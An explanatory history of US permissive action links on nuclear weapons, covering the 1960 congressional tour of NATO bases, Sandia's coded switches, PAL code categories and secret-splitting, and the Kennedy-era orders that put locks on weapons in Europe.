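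The subcommittee completed its report after Kennedy's election. A later statement from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy confirms that the report was prepared for the President and that copies were circulating in February 1961. The history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) prints long extracts, in which the members told Kennedy that the State and Defense Departments had failed to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act. They saw "serious doubt" that American custodians' limited control over weapons on alert satisfied the ban on foreign possession. They said that if the government wanted to keep the alert procedures, it should ask Congress to change the law after hearings and debate. They also wanted basic rules on custody to appear in agreements between governments, which Congress could review, rather than in arrangements between armed services.

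The members also made many practical recommendations:

- at least two American guards with every weapon in transit;
- American vehicles always on hand to evacuate warheads, and independent American means of destroying them;
- separate American and NATO communications networks, in case political indecision in an emergency led to confused signals;
- training manuals in the languages of the allied crews;
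- more specialists to deal with accidents;
- Polaris missiles in place of the five Jupiter sites planned for Turkey.

The Pentagon's history, written in 1978, describes one of these proposals as calling for PALs on all weapons in NATO Europe. The laboratories first called the device a "prescribed action link," and the armed services later insisted on "permissive." An official summary from early 1961 describes the proposal more loosely, as new means of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse. Under either description, the committee had proposed a control inside the weapon within about two months of the tour.

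It was one of several solutions the members considered. They set out six ways to organize nuclear weapons in NATO, ranging from complete American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies. Holifield and his colleagues told Kennedy plainly that the existing system was unsatisfactory, but they did not settle on a single replacement.

The report caused some irritation at the State Department. In an appraisal for senior officials, the Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961) wrote that the travelers "found what many of them hoped to find" and complained that the committee was moving into political and economic questions that belonged to other committees. The first charge has some merit, since members had been calling the custody arrangements fictional before they left Washington. Yet the same office conceded that the department's own witness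 in February 1960 had blurred, as much as possible, the line between actual hostilities and readiness for a surprise attack, which was close to what the committee had been complaining about.

### Agnew and the sentry

The best-known scene from the tour comes from later recollections. In one version, an allied aircraft, German or Turkish, stood on a runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and American nuclear weapons aboard, ready to take off at the first warning. The only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. At the German airfield, a member of the party asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. The sentry replied that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

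In other tellings, the sentry has a bolt-action rifle and nobody has told him whether to fire at the pilot or the bomb. Details like these change as people retell a story, but it matters whether the guard had a plan or no instructions. The extracts from the committee's report in the Pentagon's history do not mention a sentry.

Norstad's alert orders support the story's general setting. But a 15-minute alert would not normally require a pilot to wait in the cockpit, so that part may describe a drill or be an embellishment. The conversation probably took place in some form, but it is weak evidence of how well the Americans guarded alert aircraft elsewhere, because it concerns one guard on one day.

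Even so, a lone sentry would have met the Pentagon's "act of force" test for custody, which did not specify how much force an outsider would have to use. He would have had only moments to decide whether to shoot at an allied officer.

### A switch built for something else

Agnew already knew of a device that might help. Earlier in 1960 two Sandia engineers, Leon Smith and Don Cotter, had given him a routine briefing on new electrical safety components. In the late 1950s Smith had run the department that designed electrical parts for use across Sandia's weapon projects, and Cotter had been a supervisor under him. By 1960 Cotter was a department manager and had for years promoted switches that sense a bomb's trajectory.

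The Sandia engineers were trying to solve a problem with atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges that troops would put in place on the ground. A missile warhead can detect its own launch, but a demolition charge undergoes no similar event that would distinguish real use from ordinary handling. Don Wilkes, another Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. The pulses took the place of a launch. He had built the switch to prevent accidents, and the pulses were not a code in the cryptographic sense.

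After the tour, Agnew realized that the same switch could address the committee's worry about custody. An allied crew would still have physical possession of the bomb on its aircraft, but could not arm it without a code kept by an American.

Stevens did not work on the PAL and based this account on documents and conversations with people who did. His sequence fits the dates of the tour and the committee's report. It also helps to explain an oddity in Sandia's later policy. The PAL grew out of a safety switch, but Sandia insisted from the earliest discussions that safety and use control must not share hardware. A safety switch should close as late as possible on the way to the target, while a use-control switch should close soon after the proper authority gives permission, so that the weapon is ready.

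Agnew showed a prototype to the committee. He, Foster and Cotter later suggested other kinds of hardware for controlling the use of weapons. Meanwhile, Sandia's engineers showed prototypes and early production models at many civilian and military briefings in Washington. Cotter explained how the PAL would fit into a weapon system, and Smith explained the device. The demonstration set, with its controller and batteries, weighed about 25 pounds, and they carried it as hand luggage on TWA's daily flights between Albuquerque and Washington.

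### Why Washington listened

Iklé had proposed locks more than two years before the committee did. He had the necessary clearances, a careful argument and an audience inside the nuclear program, but he couldn't make the Pentagon respond. The committee could, and the law required the Defense Department to keep it fully informed. Its members could also enter bases that were closed to other critics of nuclear policy and, with Agnew accompanying them, judge the technical answers they received.

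The legal argument also spared the committee from having to estimate the chance that an allied pilot would take off without orders. Nobody could estimate that convincingly, and any official who tried would have insulted an ally. The committee could instead point to a law that barred foreign possession, to the assurances of 1958, and to aircraft that members had seen for themselves. The administration's defense depended on a flexible meaning of "custody," a word that does not appear in the Atomic Energy Act.

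Having a working switch made the complaint easier to act on. Without it, the options were to take bombs off allied aircraft, which would weaken the alert, or to change the law to permit joint possession, which would draw attention to the problem. With a coded switch, the bombs could stay where they were. Stevens thinks this was typical of how Sandia succeeded in those years, with its engineers showing that something was feasible well before any military customer had asked for it. The switch dealt with the danger that made the legal question urgent, but it did not settle that question, because allied aircraft still carried American bombs, even though the bombs were locked.

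A code also suited people who regretted the loss of civilian custody, because it offered civilian leaders a way to regain some control over weapons that the military would keep. Presidential orders for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left less than a tenth of the stockpile under AEC control, according to a paper attached to the *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy*. Nobody could realistically bring thousands of dispersed weapons back to AEC storage sites.

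The committee also oversaw the funds for weapons research at the laboratories that would design any lock. It had influence over military cooperation agreements too, which the two houses of Congress could reject during a 60-day waiting period. On January 6, 1961, Holifield asked the outgoing administration not to submit an agreement with Italy until the committee had reviewed the whole NATO system. Eisenhower sent it anyway on January 17, three days before leaving office. The incoming administration inherited the pending agreement, and whoever defended it would have to answer questions about everything the subcommittee had seen in Europe.

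Kennedy's advisers were already reviewing NATO's dependence on nuclear weapons, which made them receptive to the committee's report but makes its effect hard to isolate. The Pentagon's historians wrote that the Defense Department had won custody of the weapons but would soon lose control over them, and that the report "just might have" been decisive. Their judgment carries some weight because they had reason to resent the committee, whose report they called a scathing indictment. The White House also acted as though it needed the committee's support. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records that after Kennedy decided that year to resume sending weapons for allied forces, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, joined senior officials in briefing Holifield and his colleagues.

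## How does a permissive action link work?

To arm a nuclear weapon, a crew has to send electrical power and signals through a series of circuits inside it. A PAL leaves a gap in those circuits until someone enters the right code. It is meant to stop people who hold a working weapon from using it without permission, which is what the Joint Committee worried might happen in Europe. It doesn't keep anyone away from the weapon or protect it in a fire.

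Three conditions must be met before an American nuclear weapon can detonate. The computer scientist Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, lists them as authorization, environment and intent. The President or a lawful successor must have authorized the weapon's use, the weapon must have sensed the conditions of real delivery, and the officer commanding the aircraft, ship or unit must have given an unmistakable command to use it. The PAL enforces the authorization condition, but it grew out of work on the environment condition.

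### Switches that sense a launch

An environmental sensing device is a switch that closes only under the conditions of real delivery, which differ between weapons. An artillery shell, for example, has to undergo an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. The Genie air-defense missile had to speed up and then slow down, and many bombs could not arm below a set altitude, according to Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005).

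Sandia first planned for the switches in its long-range missile warheads to close as the warheads slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. The Army's Picatinny Arsenal, which designed the equipment that triggered the Jupiter warhead, objected that the switches might interfere just when its own equipment had to work. Stevens, who worked on the warhead, recalls that the schedule left no time for a dispute. He and his colleagues turned the switches around so that they closed during launch instead.

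Sandia then developed a single switch for most of the other warheads. Inside it, a piston moved along a cylinder as the missile gained speed. Air leaking past the piston controlled its movement, so a brief knock would not close the switch. The piston's diameter had to be accurate to 20 millionths of an inch. Some engineers called these switches "goof-proofers," a name that did not help persuade the armed services to adopt them.

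The nickname was accurate, because the switches protected against mistakes. They did much less to stop a crew that meant to use its weapon. A pilot who took off without orders and dropped a bomb would have produced the conditions the switch required. A thief with only the warhead would have had more difficulty, because the warhead also needed its missile.

These switches were no use for atomic demolition munitions, because anything that happened to a munition while soldiers carried it to its target could also happen in training or storage. Don Wilkes solved this problem with a switch operated by a series of pulses, which can also serve as a lock if only certain people know the series.

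Sources credit different people with the first PAL. Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons* credits a group under Simmons, a mathematician who returned to Sandia in the 1960s to work on President Kennedy's order to put locks on weapons in Europe. Stevens credits Wilkes with the switch itself. Stevens's version fits the dates better because Sandia was briefing outsiders on the switch in 1960, before Kennedy took office. Simmons later led the group that tested more advanced locks by trying to defeat them.

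### From tumbler locks to twelve digits

The simplest coded control was a mechanical combination lock, like the lock on a safe. Depending on the weapon, it blocked a circuit or kept the crew from reaching parts needed for arming. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists five-digit tumbler locks on two types of artillery shell, on the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and on the demolition munitions. The munitions that had prompted Wilkes's invention therefore still had the older kind of lock years later. The document may be more recent than its catalog date, since it refers to the Department of Energy, created in 1977.

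The electromechanical and electronic PALs came in lettered categories. The table combines the State Department's descriptions with a list in *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), from the reference website Nuclear Weapon Archive.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | Usually five digits | Opened by hand |
| Category A | One code of four digits | For missiles; entered on the ground |
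| Category B | One code of four digits | For bombs; entered on the ground or from the cockpit; later versions limited the number of tries |
| Category C | One code of six digits | Limited tries |
| Category D | Several codes of six digits | Limited tries; can unlock chosen groups of weapons |
| Category F | Several codes of 12 digits | Limited tries |

The crew of a Pershing missile, which had a Category A lock, plugged a portable controller into the weapon and entered the code before launch. Category B needed fewer wires, so the pilot could enter the code from the cockpit. This suited alert aircraft, which could take off with their bombs locked and wait for someone in authority to send the codes. On some aircraft, such as the B-1 bomber, the crew had to unlock the bombs before takeoff, and a separate coded switch then kept them from releasing the bombs until they received another code.

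Engineers designed Category D for the Army's Lance missile and gave it six codes, any of which could unlock the weapon. Commanders could assign the same code to some weapons and not others, which let them unlock one group and leave the rest locked. Elliott adds that Categories D and F accept codes that disable the weapon and training codes that make it respond as if it were arming when it isn't.

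Public accounts disagree on some details. Some give Category A five-digit codes instead of four-digit ones. Elliott groups Categories B and C as having codes of up to six digits, but the State Department lists only four digits for Category B, so the six-digit codes probably belong to Category C. Elliott also dates Category D to the 1980s, which is hard to reconcile with its origin in Lance, a missile of the early 1970s. In *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin counts the mechanical locks as the first PALs, while others use the name only for the switches that followed.

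The sources disagree more about the early hardware. Anderson describes a solenoid lock deep inside the weapon's plutonium pit and says PALs later replaced it. Stevens describes Wilkes's device as an electrical switch inside the weapon's case, and both he and the State Department treat such switches as the first category of PAL. Stevens spoke with the engineers involved and had access to classified records, so his account is more likely to be right.

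### Guessing the code

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has both the weapon and the equipment for entering codes, every code is equally likely, and each try takes ten seconds. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so the thief would need about 5,000 tries on average, which would take 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours. The next table repeats the calculation for longer codes and adds the chance of guessing the code if the lock allows only ten tries. These assumptions do not describe any particular weapon.

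| Code length | Average time, unlimited tries | Chance of success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits | 14 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| Six digits | 58 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| Twelve digits | About 160,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

Category A links allowed unlimited tries at the code. Elliott thinks their designers assumed the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands. A single officer could hardly spend 14 hours entering codes in a guarded bunker without being noticed, but a thief who had taken the weapon away could.

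Having several valid codes makes guessing easier. If any of six codes will open a six-digit lock, the chance of success in ten tries rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 17,000. This may be one reason Category F uses longer codes. Anderson reports that the laboratories found codes of more than 12 digits unusable under battlefield conditions, so the codes could not be made much longer.

Limiting the number of tries could keep a crew from using its own weapon. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout, which on the later Category B locks lasted until someone reset the device, while Bellovin writes that too many wrong codes disable the warhead. A frightened crew could trigger either result by repeatedly mistyping the code, and a saboteur who reached the weapon first could do so deliberately. The laboratories had warned in 1961 that a badly planned control system might help an enemy in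 this way.

### Splitting the code between two people

No single person is supposed to be able to unlock a weapon. Elliott describes one code divided between two people, and Nuclear Weapon Archive describes two separate codes that the crew enters at nearly the same time. Cutting a code in half protects poorly against a dishonest partner. Someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try, which would take about eight minutes on average at ten seconds a try. Anderson points out that the code would have to be twice as long to give full protection against either holder.

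A better method is to give each person a full-length number and use the sum as the code. One officer might hold 2841 and the other 4464, which add up to 7305. If the sum has five digits, they drop the first. Neither officer can learn anything about the code from their own number, because the other number could be anything.

This method fails if one of the officers dies. In 1979 the cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found ways to let any two members of a larger group recover a secret. For example, the code can be the height at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each officer receives a different point on the line. Two points determine the line, so any two officers can work out the code. An officer with only one point learns nothing about the code, since lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. Anderson writes that military systems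 typically require two holders out of a larger group, and that the problem of nuclear command helped to inspire this branch of mathematics.

The whole arsenal cannot safely share one code, because a technician who opens a bomb to replace its power supply may learn the code. Giving every weapon its own code would avoid that problem but would mean sending thousands of codes in a crisis. Anderson describes a compromise in which small batches of weapons share a code and the command system derives each batch's code from a master code. The derivation must be one-way, so that a technician who learns a batch code cannot use it to work out the master code.

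Codes also have to change, on a schedule and after any false alarm in which commanders have released them. An unused weapon can be relocked, but only if its crew cooperates. Simmons spent part of his later career looking for a way for a president to regain control of unlocked weapons after others had exploded in a war. He told Sandia Lab News that he never found one.

### Getting around the lock

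Designers worried less about an intruder guessing the code than about bypass, in which the intruder works on the weapon itself and never enters a code. A longer code does not help against bypass, a danger the Air Force's safety reviewers had already warned of in 1958. Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) concluded from published sources that bypassing the early PALs was difficult but possible. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, makes a modest claim even for later PALs, saying that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts.

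The first defense was to bury the switch deep inside the weapon, where an intruder would need time and skill to reach it. Scientists at Livermore doubted that anyone could build an indestructible lock, so in 1961 they began working instead on ways to make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with it. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered the laboratories to develop this kind of protection, and the AEC moved the work to Sandia the following year.

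The DoD manual distinguishes two versions. In active protection, the weapon detects tampering and disables its own critical parts. In command disablement, authorized people disable it, for instance because they are about to lose the site. In the early 1960s, troops in that position would have had to destroy their weapons with explosives or, as a last resort, burn them, and either method could scatter plutonium.

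Anderson quotes a 1987 assessment that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off a protected weapon without the code. Designers had to assume that a hostile government might steal several weapons and be willing to ruin most of them, so the protection could not depend on the thief making a mistake the first time. Maintenance crews also need a code to switch the protection off, and that code must be guarded too.

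Sandia's engineers usually worked to a specification, but in 1963 nobody had defined the threats that a use-control system had to withstand, so they could not easily tell whether a design was good enough. Sandia therefore had some people play the adversary, a practice it called "blackhatting." Specialists at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, spent about two weeks trying to pick the prototype switch and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as Wilkes, was not satisfied with this result and found a way to pick it.

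Security testers are usually supposed to be independent of the designers, but Stevens doubts that independence explains Kane's success, which came from knowing small electromechanical switches so well. Wilkes himself later switched to attacking other people's designs. But Sandia also worried that its staff thought too much alike, and from July 1963 to November 1965 it paid two outside firms to attack the main candidates for the advanced system. The development work was complete by the end of 1965, but Sandia had no customer for the technology and shelved it.

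### Why safety and use control stay separate

Sandia's rule that safety and use control must not share hardware is based on timing. Safety switches and use-control switches each leave a gap in the arming circuit, and both must close before the weapon can work.

When the crew of an alert aircraft receives authorization to use its bomb, it enters the code, flies to the target and releases the bomb. The use-control switch should close soon after authorization, while the crew can still correct a mistake and is still in contact with its base. The safety switch should stay open until the pilot releases the bomb, because until then the aircraft can crash or turn back. If a single switch did both jobs, closing it early would remove the protection of an open switch for the whole flight, and closing it late could leave the crew over the target with a locked bomb if there was a problem with the code.

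Sandia also kept the two subjects in different parts of its organization. In March 1967 Jack Howard relied on this separation when he objected to mechanical safing.

Safety and readiness still conflicted even with separate hardware. The B61-5 bomb had an improved safety switch that closed only when it received a distinctive signal. The aging F-4 fighters that carried the bomb in Europe could not send that signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it only when they entered the PAL code, but the Air Force chose instead to bypass the switch when crews loaded the bombs. The bombs then stood on alert with one of their two protections against accidental nuclear detonation disabled, although the coded lock still guarded against misuse.

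The DoD manual is compatible with Sandia's rule, even though it describes use control and safety as "inseparable." It requires reviewers to check whether a use-control design also meets the safety requirements, and separate switches can pass that check. Elliott goes further and argues that modern safety devices also serve as controls, because they make it harder to detonate a weapon without the proper signals. Sandia would not rely on this useful side effect, because a switch designed to resist fire and impact has not necessarily been tested against an attack by someone like Kane.

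### Did the locks lead to public-key cryptography?

In ordinary cryptography, the sender and the receiver share a secret key. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one of which the owner can publish. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it. The same idea is used in digital signatures, which let anyone check who issued a message. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and British government cryptographers had secretly found a form of it a few years earlier.

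The NSA may have discovered public key cryptography even earlier. CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, an account of a lecture by Bellovin at the University of Illinois, says that Bobby Inman, while director of the NSA, claimed without offering evidence that the agency had the technique a decade before Diffie and Hellman. In 1993, at an event marking Simmons's retirement, Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the agency, said that Kennedy's 1962 order on PALs was the basis for the invention. *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (Karn, 1997) quotes a message in which Bellovin remembered Simmons nodding vigorously.

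Simmons's own account fits poorly with this claim. About five minutes before Frazer spoke, Simmons had said that he learned of public-key cryptography from a column in *Scientific American*. Bellovin (1993) asked soon afterward why Simmons, who was so close to the PAL program, had not known about it already if the story was true. Secrecy between agencies could explain this, but that is a guess.

Matt Blaze, another cryptographer, then obtained Kennedy's order and its supporting memorandum from the Kennedy Library, with some passages blacked out. Bellovin found no mention of public-key cryptography in them, but he noticed a sentence about deterring unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. He wondered whether the need to prove who had sent an order had led the NSA to digital signatures. In 2004 he still considered the connection unclear.

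The locks probably did not use public-key cryptography. It needs keys far longer than six or 12 digits, and the United States did not deploy the prototype public-key PAL that engineers built in the late 1980s. Anderson writes that American systems now use public-key cryptography to keep a technician who learns one weapon's code from working out the master code. This could be true of the command system that distributes the codes even if the switch inside the weapon still takes a short number. But it would not show where the idea came from, because older one-way mathematical functions can also protect the master code.

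## Were the locks adopted to control allies or to prevent accidents?

On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy committed the United States to putting coded locks on all its nuclear weapons under NATO commands, for American forces as well as allied ones. Over the previous 16 months, his advisers had argued for locks because they worried about allied crews, disturbed individuals, breaches of the custody law, accidents, and American officers who might start a nuclear war on their own judgment. The documents show that the main purpose was to stop people from using weapons without authority, and that preventing accidents was at most a side benefit. Allied forces came first in the planning, but weapons for American forces accounted for more than half the cost of the program Kennedy approved.

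### Acheson's briefing

Early in 1961 Dean Acheson, a former Secretary of State, was leading a review of NATO policy for the new Kennedy administration. On February 21 he heard a briefing on the safety of nuclear weapons from Jerome Wiesner, the president's science adviser, and Marvin Stern, who dealt with strategic weapons in the Pentagon's research office. The State Department's record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*, contains nearly every argument for locks that officials used over the next two years.

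Stern had spent six months studying American strategic weapons and thought there was a serious danger of a nuclear accident. Four weeks earlier a bomber had lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and as one of its bombs fell out, lanyards had moved safety devices into the armed position. In a storage depot, Stern had found a weapon with a safety device already armed. A Nike Hercules missile with a conventional warhead had launched by mistake. Stern also feared a mistaken response to an accident. If a weapon exploded near Omaha, a bomber commander 40 miles away in Lincoln might see the mushroom cloud and conclude that the war had started.

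Wiesner then discussed Europe, where fighters carrying American bombs stood ready to take off within five minutes. At one base, American custody consisted of an officer near a telephone in the pilots' ready room and one serviceman inside the fence around two aircraft, with four guards outside it. Wiesner said the military had been operating illegally. He thought Representative Holifield, who had inspected such bases for the Joint Committee in 1960, was partly right to be concerned.

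Stern proposed bringing to Europe a coded control that he said the United States already used for some of its own bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist from RAND, suggested giving host countries a code as well, which would have let allies restrain the Americans because a weapon would need permission from both governments. The Italian government wanted "control in the use" of any nuclear weapon on its territory, according to the National Security Archive, but Washington kept the codes in American hands.

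### From a pause to an order

The AEC had already slowed the flow of weapons to Europe. On February 7, 1961, its acting chairman told Kennedy that it would defer the deployments Eisenhower had authorized four days before leaving office. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the AEC doubted that it was wise to send more weapons abroad, especially to Western Europe, and thought that further transfers to the military were eroding civilian control. Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, rejected the complaint about civilian control but agreed to hold back weapons for allied forces while the NATO review continued. On May 20, Kennedy approved deployments for American forces only.

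In April, Kennedy had issued National Security Action Memorandum (NSAM) 36, one of his numbered orders on national security policy. Its title, as recorded in SNAC's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 36*, refers to improving the security of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe "against unauthorized use" but does not mention accidents.

Accidents were more prominent in a memorandum that Stern sent to Gilpatric on March 22. John Pender, a State Department lawyer, analyzed the memorandum that July in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961). Stern saw a "finite probability" of an accidental detonation and thought an "interlock," his name for the device, could reduce it. He also expected the interlock to help satisfy the custody law. Pender doubted this because a lock could not stop an ally from seizing a weapon, although it would remove the main reason to seize one.

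Pender also thought the mechanical interlock, the only kind available soon, would do little to stop American commanders from firing too early. An electronic one might eventually let the President himself control the final arming of a weapon, but Stern had said it was some years away.

The Berlin crisis made the matter more urgent. On August 31 Kennedy asked for a study of how to tighten control over nuclear weapons in Europe, which a task force under General Earle Partridge carried out. Secretary of State Dean Rusk summarized its preliminary findings for Kennedy on October 31 in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*. The task force considered the safeguards against accidental nuclear detonation adequate, as well as those protecting weapons for American forces from seizure. But it wanted better protection for weapons meant for allied forces and urged the AEC and the Pentagon to give the lock priority.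 Since it was satisfied with the protection against accidents, it must have wanted the lock for another purpose.

Rusk explained that custodians would learn the combination only when someone authorized firing. This would restrain the American custodian as well as the allied crew. It would also make the weapons depend on communications that Partridge's group considered dangerously weak. An enemy might destroy the weapons before anyone could authorize their use.

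Scientists at Sandia and Livermore had no clear instructions and were setting their own objectives. General Maxwell Taylor, who visited the laboratories for the White House, reported that Sandia was preparing a simple lock for the Jupiter missiles. Taylor (1962), in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, wrote that this lock would guard against deliberate misuse but only delay an intruder who could take the warhead apart. Livermore wanted a lock that could also deal with saboteurs and thieves, but it would take several years and would not fit existing weapons. Taylor thought the laboratories needed to know which weapons to protect and who in the chain of command would hold the codes.

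In March 1962 Gilpatric asked Kennedy to resume deployments for allied forces. The United States had promised to support their aircraft and missiles, and he argued that withholding the warheads would badly damage the alliance. Kennedy agreed, and on April 10 he issued NSAM 143, which directed the AEC to produce permissive links for these weapons as soon as practicable.

Officials explained the decision to the Joint Committee on May 1. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* records their plan to add about 1,000 warheads to the roughly 500 already in Europe for allied forces. Locks would go first on the Jupiters, and later on aircraft bombs and the Sergeant and Pershing missiles. Kennedy had ended the pause on the basis of a plan to install locks, and Gilpatric confirmed that the new warheads would go to Europe before the locks were ready.

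### Wiesner's memorandum

Kennedy then asked Wiesner to review the technical choices and their cost. Wiesner's memorandum of May 29, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), lists four possible objectives for a lock, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. protecting weapons against a psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
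3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. making sure that an organized group or a foreign power that seized weapons by force could not use them.

The list does not include accidents. Wiesner thought existing safeguards gave some protection against a psychotic individual and that locks would make this protection "probably decisive." He did not review the legal and political requirements, so he did not claim that locks would settle the dispute over custody. He was confident that locks would deter unauthorized use by troops in a crisis or in battle. But they could not fully protect a seized weapon, so he also recommended research on making weapons self-destruct.

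How far a lock restrained American troops depended on who held its code. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold it, including the American custodian at the site. A custodian who knew the code could keep it from an allied pilot, but the lock would not restrain the custodian. If a higher headquarters held the code, neither the custodian nor the pilot could arm the weapon without permission. Wiesner presented this flexibility about who held the code as an advantage, because in an emergency commanders could release the codes to the custodians and make the weapons as ready as they had been without locks. Kennedy's later order did not settle who would hold the codes.

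Wiesner offered Kennedy five programs of increasing size, with cost estimates from the AEC.

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiters in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft normally on alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
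| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including those for British systems based in Britain | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| 4 | Alternative 3, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those on American systems in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| 5 | Alternative 4, plus weapons on American systems in Britain and for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

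In NSAM 160, Kennedy chose Alternative 5, which would cost $23.4 million. The AEC would need a supplementary appropriation from Congress for the full amount and expected to spend $10.7 million of it in the 1963 fiscal year. Alternative 3 would have covered every weapon meant for allied forces for $10.2 million. The other $13.2 million, or 56 percent of the cost of Alternative 5, was for weapons assigned to American forces.

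Much of the equipment was a stopgap. Most bombs and the longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock. Some bombs could not easily take one yet, so a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs in safes that could destroy their contents, and would do the same for the Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles and the eight-inch artillery shell.

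Wiesner proposed no device for the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon that might be stationed far forward. In October 1961 Rusk's staff had already drafted a letter for Kennedy asking whether it should go to NATO forces before the lock was available, since it was useful only in the hands of front-line troops. Such troops might feel compelled to fire before the enemy could capture or destroy their weapons. Alternative 5 also left out weapons outside NATO commands, including bombers and missiles based in the United States and weapons for American forces in the Pacific.

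### Which motive explains the order?

A lock can help in some accidents. If a crew launched a missile by mistake, a locked warhead would not arm, because nobody would have entered the code. But the lock gives no protection after a crew has unlocked the weapon, and the Jupiter warhead already had launch-sensing switches to guard against accidents. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* (1968) records that in April 1962 the AEC requested a coded device for the warhead to prevent unauthorized detonation. Accidents had helped Stern make the case for locks in 1961, but a year later Wiesner did not use accidents to justify paying for locks.

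Worry about allies explains much of the timing. Kennedy's hold applied only to weapons for allied forces, NSAM 143 ordered locks for those weapons, and the Jupiters in Italy and Turkey were to get them first. At the May briefing Senator John Pastore asked whether the matter was "at bottom a German problem." A State Department official replied that it concerned all of NATO. Gilpatric said the United States could hardly ask West Germany to hold a large part of the front without giving it the same weapons as its neighbors. But for the time being he was sending no nuclear weapons for Turkish strike aircraft.

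Political instability made it easier to imagine an ally's forces seizing nuclear weapons. Turkish officers overthrew their government in May 1960, and French generals in Algiers attempted a coup in April 1961. The Algiers revolt cannot have started the lock program, because Stern had proposed locks to Acheson two months earlier.

The locks also helped the United States keep sharing weapons. Bundy, the national security adviser, told the committee that without a common nuclear position NATO might break up into separate national nuclear forces. Senator Henry Jackson thought that sending more warheads for allied forces was itself proliferation. Officials at the briefing preferred not to publicize the details of custody on alert aircraft until the locks had made custody more effective.

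Kennedy also paid for locks on weapons assigned to American forces, which concern about allies does not explain. He may have wanted to avoid singling out allies. Bundy thought that forces with the same mission should have the same kinds of weapons, and NSAM 160 required the Defense Secretary to consult the State Department about the political problems of having weapons for both American and allied forces. That spring, Kennedy had already kept two-stage hydrogen bombs off both American and allied alert aircraft, though members of the Joint Committee objected to restricting the American aircraft. But diplomacy was probably not the only reason for including American forces, because Wiesner listed "our own" forces among those that might use weapons without authority.

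The administration's new strategy gave it a stronger reason to include them. Under flexible response, NATO would try to stop a conventional attack with conventional forces, and the President would decide whether and how to use nuclear weapons. The policy that came out of Acheson's review in April 1961 called for quickly securing the weapons in Europe against unauthorized use, and for orders forbidding local commanders to fire nuclear weapons, even in self-defense, without authority from the President or someone he had delegated it to. Acheson argued that without effective safeguards the United States could not limit its use of nuclear weapons or keep a conventional battle from turning automatically into a nuclear war. An American commander who fired too early could defeat this strategy as easily as an ally.

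Locks allowed the administration to tighten control over tactical nuclear weapons without the nuclear withdrawal that European governments feared. In *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Goodpaster, February 6*, written in 1963, staff officer Major Smith wrote that production and deployment plans since 1961 had aimed to make these weapons less available and restrict their use. Yet two months before the memorandum, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had promised the allies more of them.

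Kennedy went beyond Alternative 3, which would have been enough to control allies, but he stopped at NATO, which he had no reason to do if he wanted only to give the President control over every weapon. He faced both problems in Europe, where allied crews had access to American weapons and American units might come under pressure to use theirs in a battle with Soviet forces. Kennedy had also asked Wiesner to look only at weapons overseas, and all five of Wiesner's programs concerned Europe. Stern's claim that American-based bombers already had coded controls may also have made Europe seem more urgent, although the State Department note-taker assumed that these controls worked only with newer weapons.

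### The Jupiter order

The Cuban missile crisis came before many locks were ready. Sandia released the design for the Jupiter lock on September 25, 1962, five months after the AEC requested it, and two warheads had locks within four days. Sandia had permission to skip some of the usual development and production steps to meet the deadline.

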